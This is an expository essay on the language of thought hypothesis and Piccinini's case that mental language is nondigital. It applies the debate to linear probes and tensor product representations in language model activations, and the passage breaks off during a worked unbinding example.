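# Reading a language of thought from neural network activations when the code is not digital

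## The language of thought, digital codes and probes

According to the language of thought hypothesis, at least some thinking uses inner representations built like sentences. Philosophers often call this inner language Mentalese. In the best-known version, Mentalese resembles a digital computer's code, with distinct symbols that a processor combines by rule. A rival version keeps the sentence-like structure but drops the digital code. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2025) argues that only the rival version fits what neuroscientists know about the brain.

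The dispute also matters for artificial neural networks. Researchers study what a trained network represents by fitting small models, called probes, to the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. If a network can hold a sentence without holding a string of symbols, it is unclear what researchers should use a probe to look for, or what a successful probe shows. Piccinini writes about brains and gives no account of probing, so any application of that argument to probes is an inference.

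### Thoughts with parts

If the hypothesis is right, a person who thinks that cats chase dogs has an inner representation with separate parts that stand for cats, chasing and dogs. *Cats* is the subject and *chase dogs* is the predicate, which divides into *chase* and *dogs*. Philosophers call these parts constituents. *Cats chase* is not a constituent, because the grammar does not group those two words together. The meaning of the whole depends on the constituents and their arrangement, so *dogs chase cats* is a different thought made of the same pieces.

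Other kinds of representation lack parts of this sort. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a picture of a red dog. The word "red" can be deleted from the phrase "a red dog", but in the picture the same patch shows both the dog's colour and its shape. Logical operations also apply poorly to maps and images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* notes that the negation of a map is not a map.

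The idea of a language of thought is medieval, and William of Ockham first treated it systematically in the *Summa Logicae*, around 1323. He took from Boethius the division of discourse into written, spoken and mental. Written and spoken words have their meaning by convention, whereas the concepts that make up mental discourse signify naturally, as Spade (2006) explains in *Semantics and Mental Language*. The theory dropped from view in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Wilfrid Sellars revived it in the 1950s by modelling thought on speaking aloud and comparing both with the workings of a calculating machine. Gilbert Harman seems to have been the first to use the phrase "language of thought" in its present sense, in 1968. Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* (1975) then made it a central hypothesis of cognitive science. Fodor argued that the best psychological theories of perception,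 decision and language comprehension already relied on computation over language-like mental representations, and that this was reason enough to believe such representations exist.

Fodor also required that whenever a complex representation occurs in a mind, each of its constituents occurs too, as part of that representation. Someone thinking that cats chase dogs, for example, must have the mental word for cats present.

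### Four versions of the hypothesis

Writers have used one name for claims of very different strength. Piccinini separates four of them, with LOT short for language of thought:

- Representational LOT: some cognitive states represent things in a language-like way.
- Computational LOT: Representational LOT is true, and computation is what processes the language-like states.
- Classical LOT: Computational LOT is true, and the representations and computations are digital.
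- Nonclassical LOT: Computational LOT is true, and the representations and computations are nondigital.

To count as language-like here, thought must have constituents that play the roles of subjects and predicates. Correct combinations of these must play the role of simple sentences, such as *cats chase dogs*, and simple sentences must combine into complex ones, such as *cats chase dogs and dogs chase squirrels*. Equivalents of "all" and "some" are optional. Representational LOT requires only this structure and no mechanism, so Ockham could hold it.

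Computational LOT supplies a loosely specified mechanism, in which some physical process combines representations and transforms them in ways that respect their meaning. Digital and analog computation both qualify. The basic operations do not have to apply to mental words one at a time. The words may be spread over layers of ordinary neural activity, as long as the processing treats them in accordance with their meaning.

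Classical LOT adds an account of how computation can respect meaning. Alan Turing and other logicians showed that a machine can follow rules that refer only to the form of its symbols and still move from truths to truths. For example, it can infer *P* from *P and Q*, whatever *P* is about. This is an attractive explanation of how a physical thing could reason, but it requires symbols with a definite form. Nonclassical LOT does without that explanation. The two views agree on everything up to and including Computational LOT and disagree only about digital encoding, so Nonclassical LOT is a rival to Classical LOT rather than a further step beyond it. Piccinini argues for the nonclassical view from evidence that signals in the brain vary by degrees and do not form strings of digits.

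Some authors are hard to place in these categories. Piccinini lists Harman as a defender of Classical LOT, because Harman described a person as an automaton and seems to have meant something like a Turing machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman accepted a compositional mental language without accepting the classical theory of computation.

### What makes a code digital

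Piccinini defines a digit as a discrete state that belongs to one of finitely many types. The system that uses the digits must be able to tell the types apart reliably and to string digits together in a clear order from first to last. A digital code is made of such states. Decimal numerals, for example, use ten types of digit, and order matters because 407 and 704 contain the same digits but name different numbers. Digits do not come in degrees, so a badly written 7 is either a 7 or illegible, and it never stands for a number slightly different from seven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes digital computers in much the same way, as manipulating strings of unambiguously distinguishable states by operations sensitive to each state's position in the string.

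Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, shows that "digital" and "discrete" mean different things, though people often treat them as synonyms. A clock whose second hand moves in ticks is still analog, because a larger angle of the hand stands for a longer time. An hourglass is analog whether it holds liquid or separate grains of sand. In a shorter piece for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Maley gives the example of a thermometer that reads twenty-nine degrees. A digital display represents the number by its digits, a 2 and then a 9, while a column of mercury represents it by a magnitude, its height. Maley adds that a representation that is not analog need not be digital. Piccinini regards neural computation as a kind of its own, neither digital nor analog.

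Sorting things into categories does not require digits either. Animals constantly divide continuous variation into kinds. People, for example, walk, jog or run rather than using an even spread of gaits, and they often perceive a sudden change at some point along a physically gradual scale. A nervous system can produce these effects by exaggerating differences near a boundary while its signals stay graded. Piccinini thinks mental words need only categories of this sort.

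The word "symbol" causes more confusion, because two of its meanings don't imply a digital code. For the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, a symbol is a sign with an arbitrary meaning. The word "cat" means cats even though it neither resembles them nor results from them. A spoken "cat" is just as arbitrary, yet its sound varies continuously in pitch, length and loudness. Other writers use "symbol" for a representation that is amodal, or not tied to any one of the senses. People can hear a sentence, see it or read it by touch in Braille, but a representation can be amodal without being language-like, let alone digital.

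Piccinini's example of language without a digital code is cursive handwriting. In a handwritten "cats chase dogs", the strokes of one letter run into the next and no mark separates the *c* of "cats" from the *a*, but the sentence still means that cats chase dogs. A digital photograph is the reverse case, a digital code with no sentence-like structure. Digital encoding is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a language-like representation.

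A defender of Classical LOT could reply that cursive is only a loose way of writing a digital alphabet, since the reader ends up with letters from a stock of twenty-six in a fixed order. The reader does end up with discrete letters, but this doesn't settle whether they were already in the ink or came into being when somebody sorted the strokes. The same doubt arises for a probe that sorts activations into words.

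### From tokens to activations

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Most current ones use a design called the transformer. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned during training, which may have several thousand entries. Each layer of the network then revises the vector at every position in the text.

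A layer works in two steps. In the first, called attention, the vector at each position takes in information from the vectors at earlier positions, in proportions that the network computes for each text. In the second, a smaller network transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds the results of both steps to the vector it received and passes the sum on. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

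An activation here is the vector at one layer for one token, or piece of the input. If each word of "cats chase dogs" is a single token, the vector at "cats" can't hold any information about what the cats chase, because information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, while the vector at "dogs" may hold information about all three words. Reading the sentence from the network therefore requires choosing a position as well as a layer.

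The tokens satisfy the definition of a digital code because they come from a finite stock of types, can be told apart without uncertainty, and have a definite order. The steps between the input and output tokens look different. Piccinini counts large language models as Nonclassical because they encode information as values along many continuous scales and process it with operations such as matrix multiplication. But Piccinini also describes a grey area between the two camps, containing networks whose inputs and outputs are digital and whose intermediate steps are not, and language models seem to fit that description just as well. The chip stores every number in binary digits, but that is a fact about the machine running the network and does not show that the network encodes *cats* as a digit.

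### What a linear probe computes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the standard tool. A linear probe takes the activation at one layer, multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, adds up the products and adds one further constant, the bias. For a yes-or-no question the probe answers yes when the total exceeds a threshold, which can be set at zero. Written out, the score for an activation *h* is

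w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b.

The researcher trains the probe's weights and bias on labelled examples and leaves the network unchanged. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

In an invented example with three-number activations, a researcher trains a probe to detect whether the subject of a sentence is *cats*. The trained probe has weights 2, 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, and it outputs yes when the score is above zero. For "cats chase dogs", the activation at the last word is (0.9, −0.2, 0.4), so the score is 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7 and the output is yes. For "dogs chase cats", the activation is (0.1, 0.6, 0.5), so the score is 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the output is no. If the first number of the first activation falls smoothly from 0.9, the output is still yes at 0.6, where the score is 0.1, but it is no at 0.5, where the score is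 −0.1. The activation changes smoothly, and the sharp line between yes and no comes from the probe's threshold.

Alain and Bengio studied networks that classify images. In one of them, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last. No layer can add information about the image that the layer below it lacked, so they explain the drop by saying that later layers put the information into a more convenient form. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the raw file. The dump contains more information than the photograph, but a person would need the photograph to recognize the lion quickly enough to escape.

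Researchers have since applied probing to language models. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting vulnerabilities in computer code, describes the usual setup, in which researchers place a probe after each layer to predict a property chosen in advance, such as the number of lines in a piece of code. Researchers have also used the directions that probes identify to steer a model's activations, according to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026).

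### A sentence, or the makings of one

Suppose a probe correctly recovers "the subject is *cats*" from a model's activations for every sentence a researcher tries. Has the probe read part of a sentence that the network contains, or only found information from which a sentence can be built?

High accuracy does not decide the matter. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy language, taken from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates make a hundred sentences. One speaker might understand them by knowing the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Another might have learned a hundred separate facts, one per sentence, and the two would still agree about every sentence.

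A network could be built like the second speaker. Its activation would have a hundred entries, and each sentence would switch on a different one. A linear probe could then detect the name *a* with a weight of 1 on the ten entries for sentences about *a*, a weight of 0 on the rest and a bias of −0.5. It would never make a mistake, even though no part of the activation stands for *a*. Evans's test for speakers was to teach them one sentence with a new name and see whether they understood the name with other predicates. The probe would fail a similar test. If one of the ten sentences about *a* were left out of its training data, the remaining data would give no basis for putting any weight on that sentence's entry.

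Even a network that has learned nothing can improve a probe's accuracy. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten numerals, the random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The information was in the images, and the random layers happened to make it easier to extract.

A probe may also find a state that the network does not use. In a review of Fodor's book, Daniel Dennett told of a programmer who said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the program's moves, but no state inside the program meant this. Fodor's defenders usually answer that the program never consults such a rule, and that the language of thought hypothesis requires an explicit representation only where the process uses one. By that standard, a probe's success with *cats* is incomplete evidence until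 someone shows that later layers depend on the state it found.

Piccinini claims that language models confirm Representational and Computational LOT to the extent that they process language by having states that mirror linguistic structure. The same gap arises here. A probe can help show that a model has such states, but the probe's accuracy cannot establish whether the model uses them to process language.

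## The argument that a mental language is not digital

Piccinini argues against Classical LOT by elimination. Any mental language that takes part in computation needs machinery that can process it. Animals think with nervous systems, so neurons have to supply that machinery. If neurons cannot supply what a digital language needs, and separate evidence shows that some human thought has sentence-like structure, only the nondigital version remains. Piccinini posted the paper as a preprint in October 2025.

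### The level between algorithm and hardware

David Marr's influential 1982 book described computing systems at three levels. For a machine that multiplies, the first level is the function it computes, multiplication. The second is the algorithm, such as adding up partial products. The third is the physical device, such as a microchip. Defenders of Classical LOT have relied on a similar scheme to argue that psychologists discover the algorithms and representations, while neuroscientists discover only how the brain implements them.

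Piccinini adds a level between the algorithm and the device, which Marr had included in a 1976 paper with Tomaso Poggio but then left out of his book. This level is the computational architecture, meaning the working parts, such as processors and memories, and how they fit together. In an ordinary computer, the parts consist of logic gates, which perform simple operations on binary digits. Engineers have made gates from vacuum tubes, relays and integrated circuits, so the architecture requires gates but no particular technology. An analog computer needs different parts, such as integrators, which engineers have made from balls rotating on a disc and from electronic amplifiers.

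Facts about neurons are therefore also evidence about the algorithm. If nothing in the brain functions as a logic gate or some other digital component, then the brain cannot run digital algorithms, and a psychological theory that depends on them is false.

Stronger versions of Classical LOT need more machinery. Weak Classical LOT needs parts whose states digitally encode mental words and their order, and digital operations on those states. Moderate Classical LOT adds a memory separate from the processors, and controls that track what each memory location holds. Strong Classical LOT adds programs that are stored in the memory and direct the processors, as in a desktop computer.

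### What behaviour leaves open

Defenders of Classical LOT often argue that a digital symbol system could do something that people or animals can do, that some rival could not, and that the mind is therefore probably a digital symbol system. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued this way in 1988 from the systematic connections between the thoughts a person can have. Randy Gallistel and Adam King did so in 2009 from animal memory, which they thought the strengths of connections between neurons could not explain.

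Piccinini replies that ruling out one rival does not rule out the others. A brain is finite, so without external aids such as pencil and paper, its abilities are at most those of a very large finite state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each input. A machine with the same abilities can be built in many ways, some digital and some not. So a digital model that matches human behaviour, down to error rates and reaction times, does not show that the brain works digitally.

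A system could carry out any computation without being digital. It would need only unbounded memory, the ability to store instructions and data, and the ability to let the instructions control what it does, none of which has to be digital. This answers the objection that a theory of thought should describe what a mind could do with unlimited memory, and that such an idealised mind could carry out any computation. Piccinini accepts a version of this idealisation, since people can follow any sequence of instructions they can memorise, on any data they can memorise, until they run out of memory.

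By the same reasoning, a language model's fluent output does not show whether its activations contain digital symbols, graded ones, or no sentence-like parts.

### Evidence that some thought is sentence-like

Refuting Classical LOT would support the nonclassical version only if some thought is language-like. Piccinini gives three reasons to think that some is, all drawn from humans.

One argument for a mental language comes from ordinary speech. Listeners have to supply much that utterances leave out, such as which meaning of an ambiguous word the speaker intends. People also learn to follow arguments built with words like "if" and "not". Piccinini finds it hard to see how they could do so without inner states that track this structure, including its unspoken parts. Brain recordings also show neural activity, during both speaking and listening, that mirrors some of the structure of the utterance.

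Many people report inner speech, a silent monologue in a language they know. Researchers have found neural signatures of it, and there is evidence that some of it is unconscious and that it improves some kinds of thinking.

The remaining argument is based on grammar. Wolfram Hinzen and colleagues argued in 2024 that natural languages encode features such as person (the difference between *I* and *you*) and tense (*is* and *was*) that have no known counterpart outside language. People have thoughts with these features, so the brain states behind those thoughts must represent things in a language-like way. Because the features belong to natural languages, this argument is not evidence for a separate Mentalese.

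The argument from speech somewhat resembles the arguments Piccinini rejects, because it too infers what must underlie an ability. It is safer because it concludes only that inner states share some structure with language, without specifying a code, and because the brain recordings independently support it. But all three grounds concern speech, or thoughts that a person could put into words, so they don't support attributing a language of thought to a rat.

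Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues go further and propose that humans have several inner languages, for mathematics, music and shape among other things, and that these resemble computer languages. Their experiments use regular sequences, such as tones in the order AABBAABB, or locations that trace out a zigzag or a square. A short recipe with nested repetitions can generate each sequence. For example, AABBAABB is "two As, then two Bs" done twice. Schooled adults were better at memorising and predicting regular sequences than less regular ones, and better at noticing deviations in them. For the geometric sequences, magnetic recordings suggested that the brain encoded the individual locations, the geometric relation between one location and the next, and where each step came in the sequence. Monkeys either lacked this ability or acquired it slowly, and preschoolers and adults without Western-style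 schooling came somewhere in between.

Piccinini agrees that people compress the sequences, but he lists five mechanisms that could do this, from a graded code that is not at all language-like to a stored computer program, and the results fit all five. He guesses that people use a compressed sensorimotor code that schooling strengthens and that language may help them acquire. But in the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, which discusses a book about concepts, the book's author suggests that the tasks may involve fairly general computations that do not draw on language processing, and arguably a general ability to combine representations. If so, structured thought may extend further than Piccinini's three grounds suggest, although it still need not be digital.

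### Six marks of a language of thought

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) give the most ambitious recent defence of the hypothesis in *The best game in town*. They look for a language of thought where natural language seems least involved: in vision, in the reasoning of infants and animals, and in quick automatic judgements. They describe a language of thought by six properties.

- Discrete constituents: one part can drop out and leave the others intact, like "red" in "a red dog".
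- Role-filler independence: *John* is the same element in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and the role of the one who loves is the same whoever fills it.
- Predicate–argument structure: a predicate applies to an argument to make something true or false, as in "John smokes".
- Logical operators: there are separate symbols for *not*, *and*, *or* and *if*.
- Inferential promiscuity: the representations can enter into inferences automatically, without help from natural language.
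- Abstract content: a symbol can stand for bottles in general and for no particular shape or colour of bottle.

A system does not need all six properties to count as a language of thought, and it can have some of them to a greater or lesser degree. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that the six cluster, so that finding some in a system makes the others more likely. This is a substantial prediction because the evidence for one property may be very different from the evidence for another.

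Their most detailed example is the object file, a temporary record that the visual system uses to follow one object as it moves. People can keep track of an object while its features change, and even after they have forgotten the features. They can forget whether a book was open and still remember its colour. They also sometimes remember a feature of one object as belonging to another. Infants who cannot yet speak sometimes lose an object's features and keep only a pointer to it. The parts of the record seem to separate cleanly and recombine, as one would expect if it had discrete constituents and role-filler independence.

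Piccinini thinks that even all six properties together would not amount to a language, which has subjects, predicates and sentences. Four of the properties occur in systems that have nothing like these. For example, pictograms can combine discrete parts, and artificial networks can represent abstract content. The other two properties are ambiguous. "Predicate–argument structure" might mean only that the system ties a property to an object, which doesn't require sentences. "Logical operators" might mean only that the system does something equivalent to reasoning with *or*, which a simple network can do without a symbol for *or*.

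The ambiguity about logic affects how to interpret a well-known experiment. An experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups behind a screen and then shows that one cup is empty. Humans and some other animals go straight to the remaining cup, as if they had reasoned "A or B, not A, therefore B". Piccinini argues that they could do this without a symbol for *or*. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2023) doubts that animals and prelinguistic children make the logical inference.

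In *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum reply to critics who say the six properties are too easy to find. They point out that the object-file experiments could have had the opposite result. If visual memory stored an object's features as a single bundle, as researchers once believed, the features would have faded together. They also admit they are unsure whether the six properties make something a language of thought or are only symptoms of some deeper mechanism. If the properties are only symptoms, a deep network could have all six without having a language of thought.

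Human thought may not keep roles very independent of their fillers either. *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (Lupyan, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants had to sort scenes by who was acting and who was acted upon. About 40% failed to discover the rule in the time they had. Those who did applied it more readily to typical agents than to untypical ones, which would be odd if the role of agent were fully independent of whoever fills it. So a network that treats some subjects as better subjects than others might still resemble a human thinker.

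Much of this disagreement is about how much structure a system needs to count as a language. The object-file evidence is neutral between digital and nondigital codes, since graded representations could also have separable parts. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues call their structures "classical" and "symbolic", but Piccinini finds it unclear whether they mean to require digits, and says he would welcome them as allies if they do not.

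### Structure without symbol processing

In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, the philosopher David Chalmers means much the same as Piccinini by "representational LOT", but uses "computational LOT" for a more demanding thesis than Piccinini does. Chalmers's version requires that the smallest items with a meaning also be the smallest items on which the computation operates. Most neural networks don't meet this requirement, because they compute with individual units but spread the representation of a person or an office over many of them. Chalmers therefore thinks a network could contain a structured representation of *Biden is president* without processing symbols, and that language models arguably do.

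Classicists often say that such a network merely implements a symbol system. Chalmers answers that one algorithm implements another only if it is a more detailed version of the same procedure, with the same inputs and outputs. A network can combine representations and take them apart, as a symbol system does, but it can also transform a whole representation without taking it apart. Chalmers thinks operations of the second kind probably account for most of what networks can do. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that combining representations is already a kind of computation, so evidence that a mind combines them is evidence that it computes over them, whatever the underlying mechanism.

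Chalmers's distinction differs from the one between digital and nondigital, because a system can be digital and still lack symbols in his demanding sense. One of his examples is a scheme by Steven Piantadosi that builds representations out of two primitive operators, S and K, borrowed from logic. The operators are as discrete as any computer code, but neither represents anything the system thinks about.

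In *The neural ingredients for a language of thought are available*, Kazanina and Poeppel believe they have found the symbols in cells that rodents use to navigate. A place cell fires when the animal is in one small region, and may do so in the dark as well as in response to a landmark. A grid cell fires at many locations, which form a triangular grid and can serve as coordinates. A border cell fires beside an obstacle, such as the wall of a square or round enclosure or a barrier newly placed inside. They treat the border cell as a predicate, BOUNDARY(X), that is true of some locations and false of others.

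Piccinini draws the opposite conclusion from the same cells: if ordinary neurons count as predicates, the language of thought is thoroughly nondigital and very different from the natural and formal languages that inspired the idea. A typical map of such a cell's activity shows a peak surrounded by weaker firing. To turn this into "true" and "false", someone has to choose a threshold, just as they do to turn a probe's graded score into yes or no.

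### Spikes, memory and modules

Neurons communicate mostly by spikes, brief electrical pulses that a neuron either sends or does not. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled spikes as digital signals, and Piccinini regards their model as probably the biggest historical influence on Classical LOT. *Between Fodor and Sellars* (Dong 2024), a master's thesis that Piccinini supervised, cites all-or-none firing in support of digital computation in the brain, and argues for a language of thought with room for both digital and analog processes.

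However, all-or-none pulses do not by themselves make a code digital. If a neuron could send at most one spike in each hundredth of a second, and the receiving neurons used the same time slots, then a spike, an empty slot and two more spikes would represent 1011. Without shared slots, the silence between two spikes could represent one 0 or five. Real spikes do not occur in well-defined slots, and different neurons synchronize only approximately. Receiving cells respond to how often spikes arrive and exactly when, both of which vary continuously. In the 1990s some researchers searched for repeating groups of three or four spikes that might have served as code words, but the patterns they found turned out to be statistical artefacts.

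Position in the brain carries information, much as position in a numeral does. Neighbouring columns of cells in the visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. But the activity in each column is graded and the columns blend into one another, so they do not form a row of separate digits.

Memory also works differently in brains and computers. A computer's memory has distinct locations, each of which can hold any pattern of digits until a processor retrieves it. In the brain, the same populations of neurons process information, store it and learn from it, and each population can store only the kinds of information it specialises in. Gallistel has suggested that a digital memory might lie inside neurons, in molecules of RNA. Researchers have transferred a simple form of learning from one sea slug to another by transferring RNA, which is some evidence that molecules play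 a part in memory. Piccinini does not think this helps Classical LOT, because the molecules may record which connections a neuron should make, and any digital result computed inside a cell would have to become a train of spikes before it could affect thought or movement.

The brain also does not divide neatly into modules with their own processors and memories. One structure often contributes to several abilities, different structures can do the same job, and what a structure computes changes by degrees with the animal's task.

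The evidence on memory and modules counts only against Moderate and Strong Classical LOT, which need separate components. Weak Classical LOT could be true even if the brain were one large, undivided automaton. The argument against the weak version therefore rests mostly on the graded signals, and so depends on whether graded signals can together form a digital system.

### Could graded neurons run a digital mind?

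Two anonymous readers raised almost the same objection with Piccinini. One granted that neurons are messy, graded and noisy, but suggested that large populations of them might still behave, as a whole, like a system that processes discrete symbols according to rules. The classical mind would then be what computer scientists call a virtual machine, one that exists only in the operation of another machine, in this case the brain.

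In the footnote that quotes these readers, Piccinini answers that a virtual machine consists of data and instructions in the memory of a digital computer. The brain could host one only if it already had a digital, program-controlled architecture, so the objection assumes what it sets out to prove. This is correct about virtual machines in the technical sense, but the readers seem to have meant something broader. The voltages in a computer chip vary continuously, but its parts work together in a way that makes the chip digital without a virtual machine.

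Piccinini's better answer, in the main text, is that almost any physical material can carry a digital code, but only under strict control. Computer engineers place components precisely, synchronise them with clocks and add control circuits so that only certain states at certain moments count. Such control leaves physical traces, which neuroscientists have not found in the brain. Activity in large populations of neurons appears to stay as graded as the spikes that make it up, and the wiring is partly random, whereas digital circuits need exact connections. Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues have shown that groups of idealised spiking neurons could in principle carry out any computation, but this does not show that real neurons do. Piccinini tentatively allows one exception, which is that some neural systems may come close to digital computation at a coarse level when people follow memorised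 instructions step by step.

This reply depends on neuroscientists being able to recognise a digital architecture if there were one. A 2017 study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording gives some reason to doubt that they could. Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a microprocessor whose organisation engineers know completely, as if it were a brain. They damaged parts of it to see what stopped working, analysed its signals as if they were spikes, and looked for parts whose activity rose and fell together. These standard methods did not recover the chip's hierarchy or its modules.

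In a reply to another reader about the study, Piccinini points out that a different group had already worked out how the same chip operates in 2010 by tracing it transistor by transistor. Fine enough methods can therefore reveal a digital architecture. Piccinini adds that anyone who believes in a hidden architecture should provide evidence for it. Both points are fair, but the 2010 group succeeded with much finer methods than the ones that failed. A shared clock would presumably be easier to detect than a hierarchy of modules, so its absence from the brain is stronger evidence against a digital architecture. The evidence doesn't support Classical LOT and makes it unlikely, but Piccinini's conclusion that the evidence rules it out seems a little too strong.

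What Piccinini puts in its place is modest, and comes down to three theses:

- (A) Biological brains represent and compute nondigitally.
- (B) At least in humans, an architecture of this kind is capable of thinking that supports language processing and draws support from it.
- (C) Some of the neural representations involved in that thinking mirror some of the structure of natural language and represent things in a language-like way.

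The theses do not require a Mentalese distinct from the languages people speak. They also require a likeness to language only at a coarse level of detail.

### Where language models fit

None of the three theses is about artificial networks, but Piccinini uses language models as supporting evidence. Some classicists have held that only a digital symbol system could acquire and process language. Language models do this better than earlier symbolic systems, and Piccinini takes this to refute the claim. The refutation works only if language models are not themselves digital symbol systems. Piccinini calls them Nonclassical because of their continuous scales and matrix operations, and gives two more reasons in a footnote. They compress statistical patterns, ranging from fragments of words to the topic of a whole discourse, instead of encoding syntax explicitly. They also learn by association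 rather than by testing explicit hypotheses.

Most of the case rests on one of the four reasons, the continuous scales. Piccinini says the operations are nondigital because the encoding is, so they add little. A history of training cannot show that a network is nondigital, because elsewhere in the paper Piccinini describes networks that encode information digitally and acquire their organisation through training. The claim about syntax has to be checked by examining trained networks, and a model might come to represent syntax because doing so helps it compress the statistics.

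Language models take in and give out digital tokens, which puts them in Piccinini's grey area and makes the classification less secure. Piccinini says that it hardly matters how we classify networks in that area, because they are not realistic models of the brain. That is reasonable in a paper about brains, but someone who wants to read a network's activations needs to know whether the intermediate steps are digital, and Piccinini settles this in the footnote only by how he describes those steps.

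Most of the evidence from brains does not carry over to transformers. Neural spikes have no time slots, but a transformer processes its layers in a fixed order and keeps a separate vector for each position in the text. A language model's weights also usually stay fixed while it reads a prompt, whereas brains learn as they process. A transformer therefore has by design much of the regimentation that Piccinini says the brain lacks, but its design does not limit activations to a small set of distinct states.

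Language models run on digital chips, so in one sense their activations are digital. If a chip uses sixteen binary digits for each number, an entry in an activation can take at most 65,536 values. A vector with 4,000 entries is then a string of 64,000 binary digits, which meets Piccinini's definition of a digital string. But if this were enough to make a system Classical, every computer simulation of a brain or a thunderstorm would be Classical too.

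How the network encodes words matters more than whether the chip is digital. Each token in the vocabulary has a number, and changing the last digit of that number selects a different token, perhaps with an unrelated meaning. But changing the last binary digit of one entry in an activation usually shifts the vector only slightly and barely affects what the network does with it. Chalmers's test gives a similar result, because the chip adds and multiplies single numbers, and a single number in an activation usually does not stand for a word. So the digits in the chip do not make the network Classical.

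Still, different levels of a system can have different formats. The chip's binary circuits can support a network whose states vary, for practical purposes, by degrees. Training might then push those states into a few well-separated clusters, which later layers would treat as symbols. This is the anonymous readers' objection, and it is harder to dismiss for a transformer than for a brain because a transformer already has fixed steps and separate positions. A transformer's design neither guarantees such clusters nor rules them out, but researchers can look for them directly because they can record and change any number in the network.

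## How a vector can hold a sentence

A reader can point to the subject of a written sentence because each word has its own place. In an activation, each number may contribute to many words at once, and Russin and colleagues observe that there is no natural notion of a part in such distributed codes. To find a subject and a predicate in an activation, a researcher needs an account of how a list of numbers could contain them. Cognitive scientists had worked out one by 1990, but philosophers still disagree about whether the parts it describes are really there.

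### Adding word vectors loses their order

The simplest way to combine word vectors is to add them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which *dogs* is (2.0, −0.3) and *jump* is (0.6, 1.8), so *dogs jump* is (2.6, 1.5). Many methods for studying networks, including linear probes, are consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present.

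If the vector for a sentence is just the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same vector, because the order of terms doesn't change a sum. No probe could distinguish them. The same problem affects 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and Lewis Carroll's pair "I breathe when I sleep" and "I sleep when I breathe". Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network has to bind each element to its position.

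One solution is to give every combination of word and position its own vector, so that the vectors for *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object* are no more alike than those for two unrelated words. Sums of these vectors would distinguish the two sentences. But a network with 50,000 words and 20 positions would have to learn a million vectors, and what it learned about cats as subjects would not help it with cats as objects. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way because it would require such a large vocabulary.

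### Multiplying fillers by roles

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a solution that uses fewer vectors, the tensor product representation (TPR). It treats a structure as a set of elements, called fillers, each paired with a position, called a role. In "cats chase dogs", *cats* fills the subject role. The network needs one vector for each filler and one for each role, which comes to 50,020 vectors in the example above instead of a million.

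To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every entry of the filler vector *f* by every entry of the role vector *r*. The result is a table of numbers called the tensor product, written *f* ⊗ *r*, with one row for each entry of the filler and one column for each entry of the role. The code for a whole sentence is the sum of the tables for its filler-role pairs.

A small example, which leaves out the verb, shows the arithmetic. Let the vectors be

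- cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1)
- subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1).

Binding *cats* to the subject role gives a table with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Binding *dogs* to the object role gives rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). Adding the two tables gives the code for "cats chase dogs", with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The same steps for "dogs chase cats" give rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), so the two sentences now have different codes even though they contain the same words.

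A procedure called unbinding recovers the parts. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", we multiply the entries of each row by those of (½, ½) and add the products. The top row gives ½ + ½ = 1 and the bottom row gives ½ − ½ = 0, so the result is (1, 0), which is *cats*. For "dogs chase cats", the same procedure gives (0, 1), which is *dogs*. Using (½, −½) instead recovers the object.

The general rule for an unbinding vector *u* is

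(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) u = Σ fᵢ (rᵢ · u),

where rᵢ · u means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. If this comes to 1 for the desired role and 0 for all the others, only the desired filler remains. The vector (½, ½) gives 1 with the subject's (1, 1) and 0 with the object's (1, −1).

Exact unbinding is possible when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a combination of the others. If role vectors have two entries, at most two roles can be independent. Suppose the verb gets the role vector (1, 0), halfway between subject and object, and the fillers get a third entry, so that *cats* is (1, 0, 0), *dogs* is (0, 1, 0) and *chase* is (0, 0, 1). Unbinding the subject of "cats chase dogs" with (½, ½) now gives (1, 0, ½), which is *cats* with half of *chase* mixed in. The result is still closest to *cats*, so picking the nearest word would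 give the right answer. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding is often accurate in practice even when the roles are not independent.

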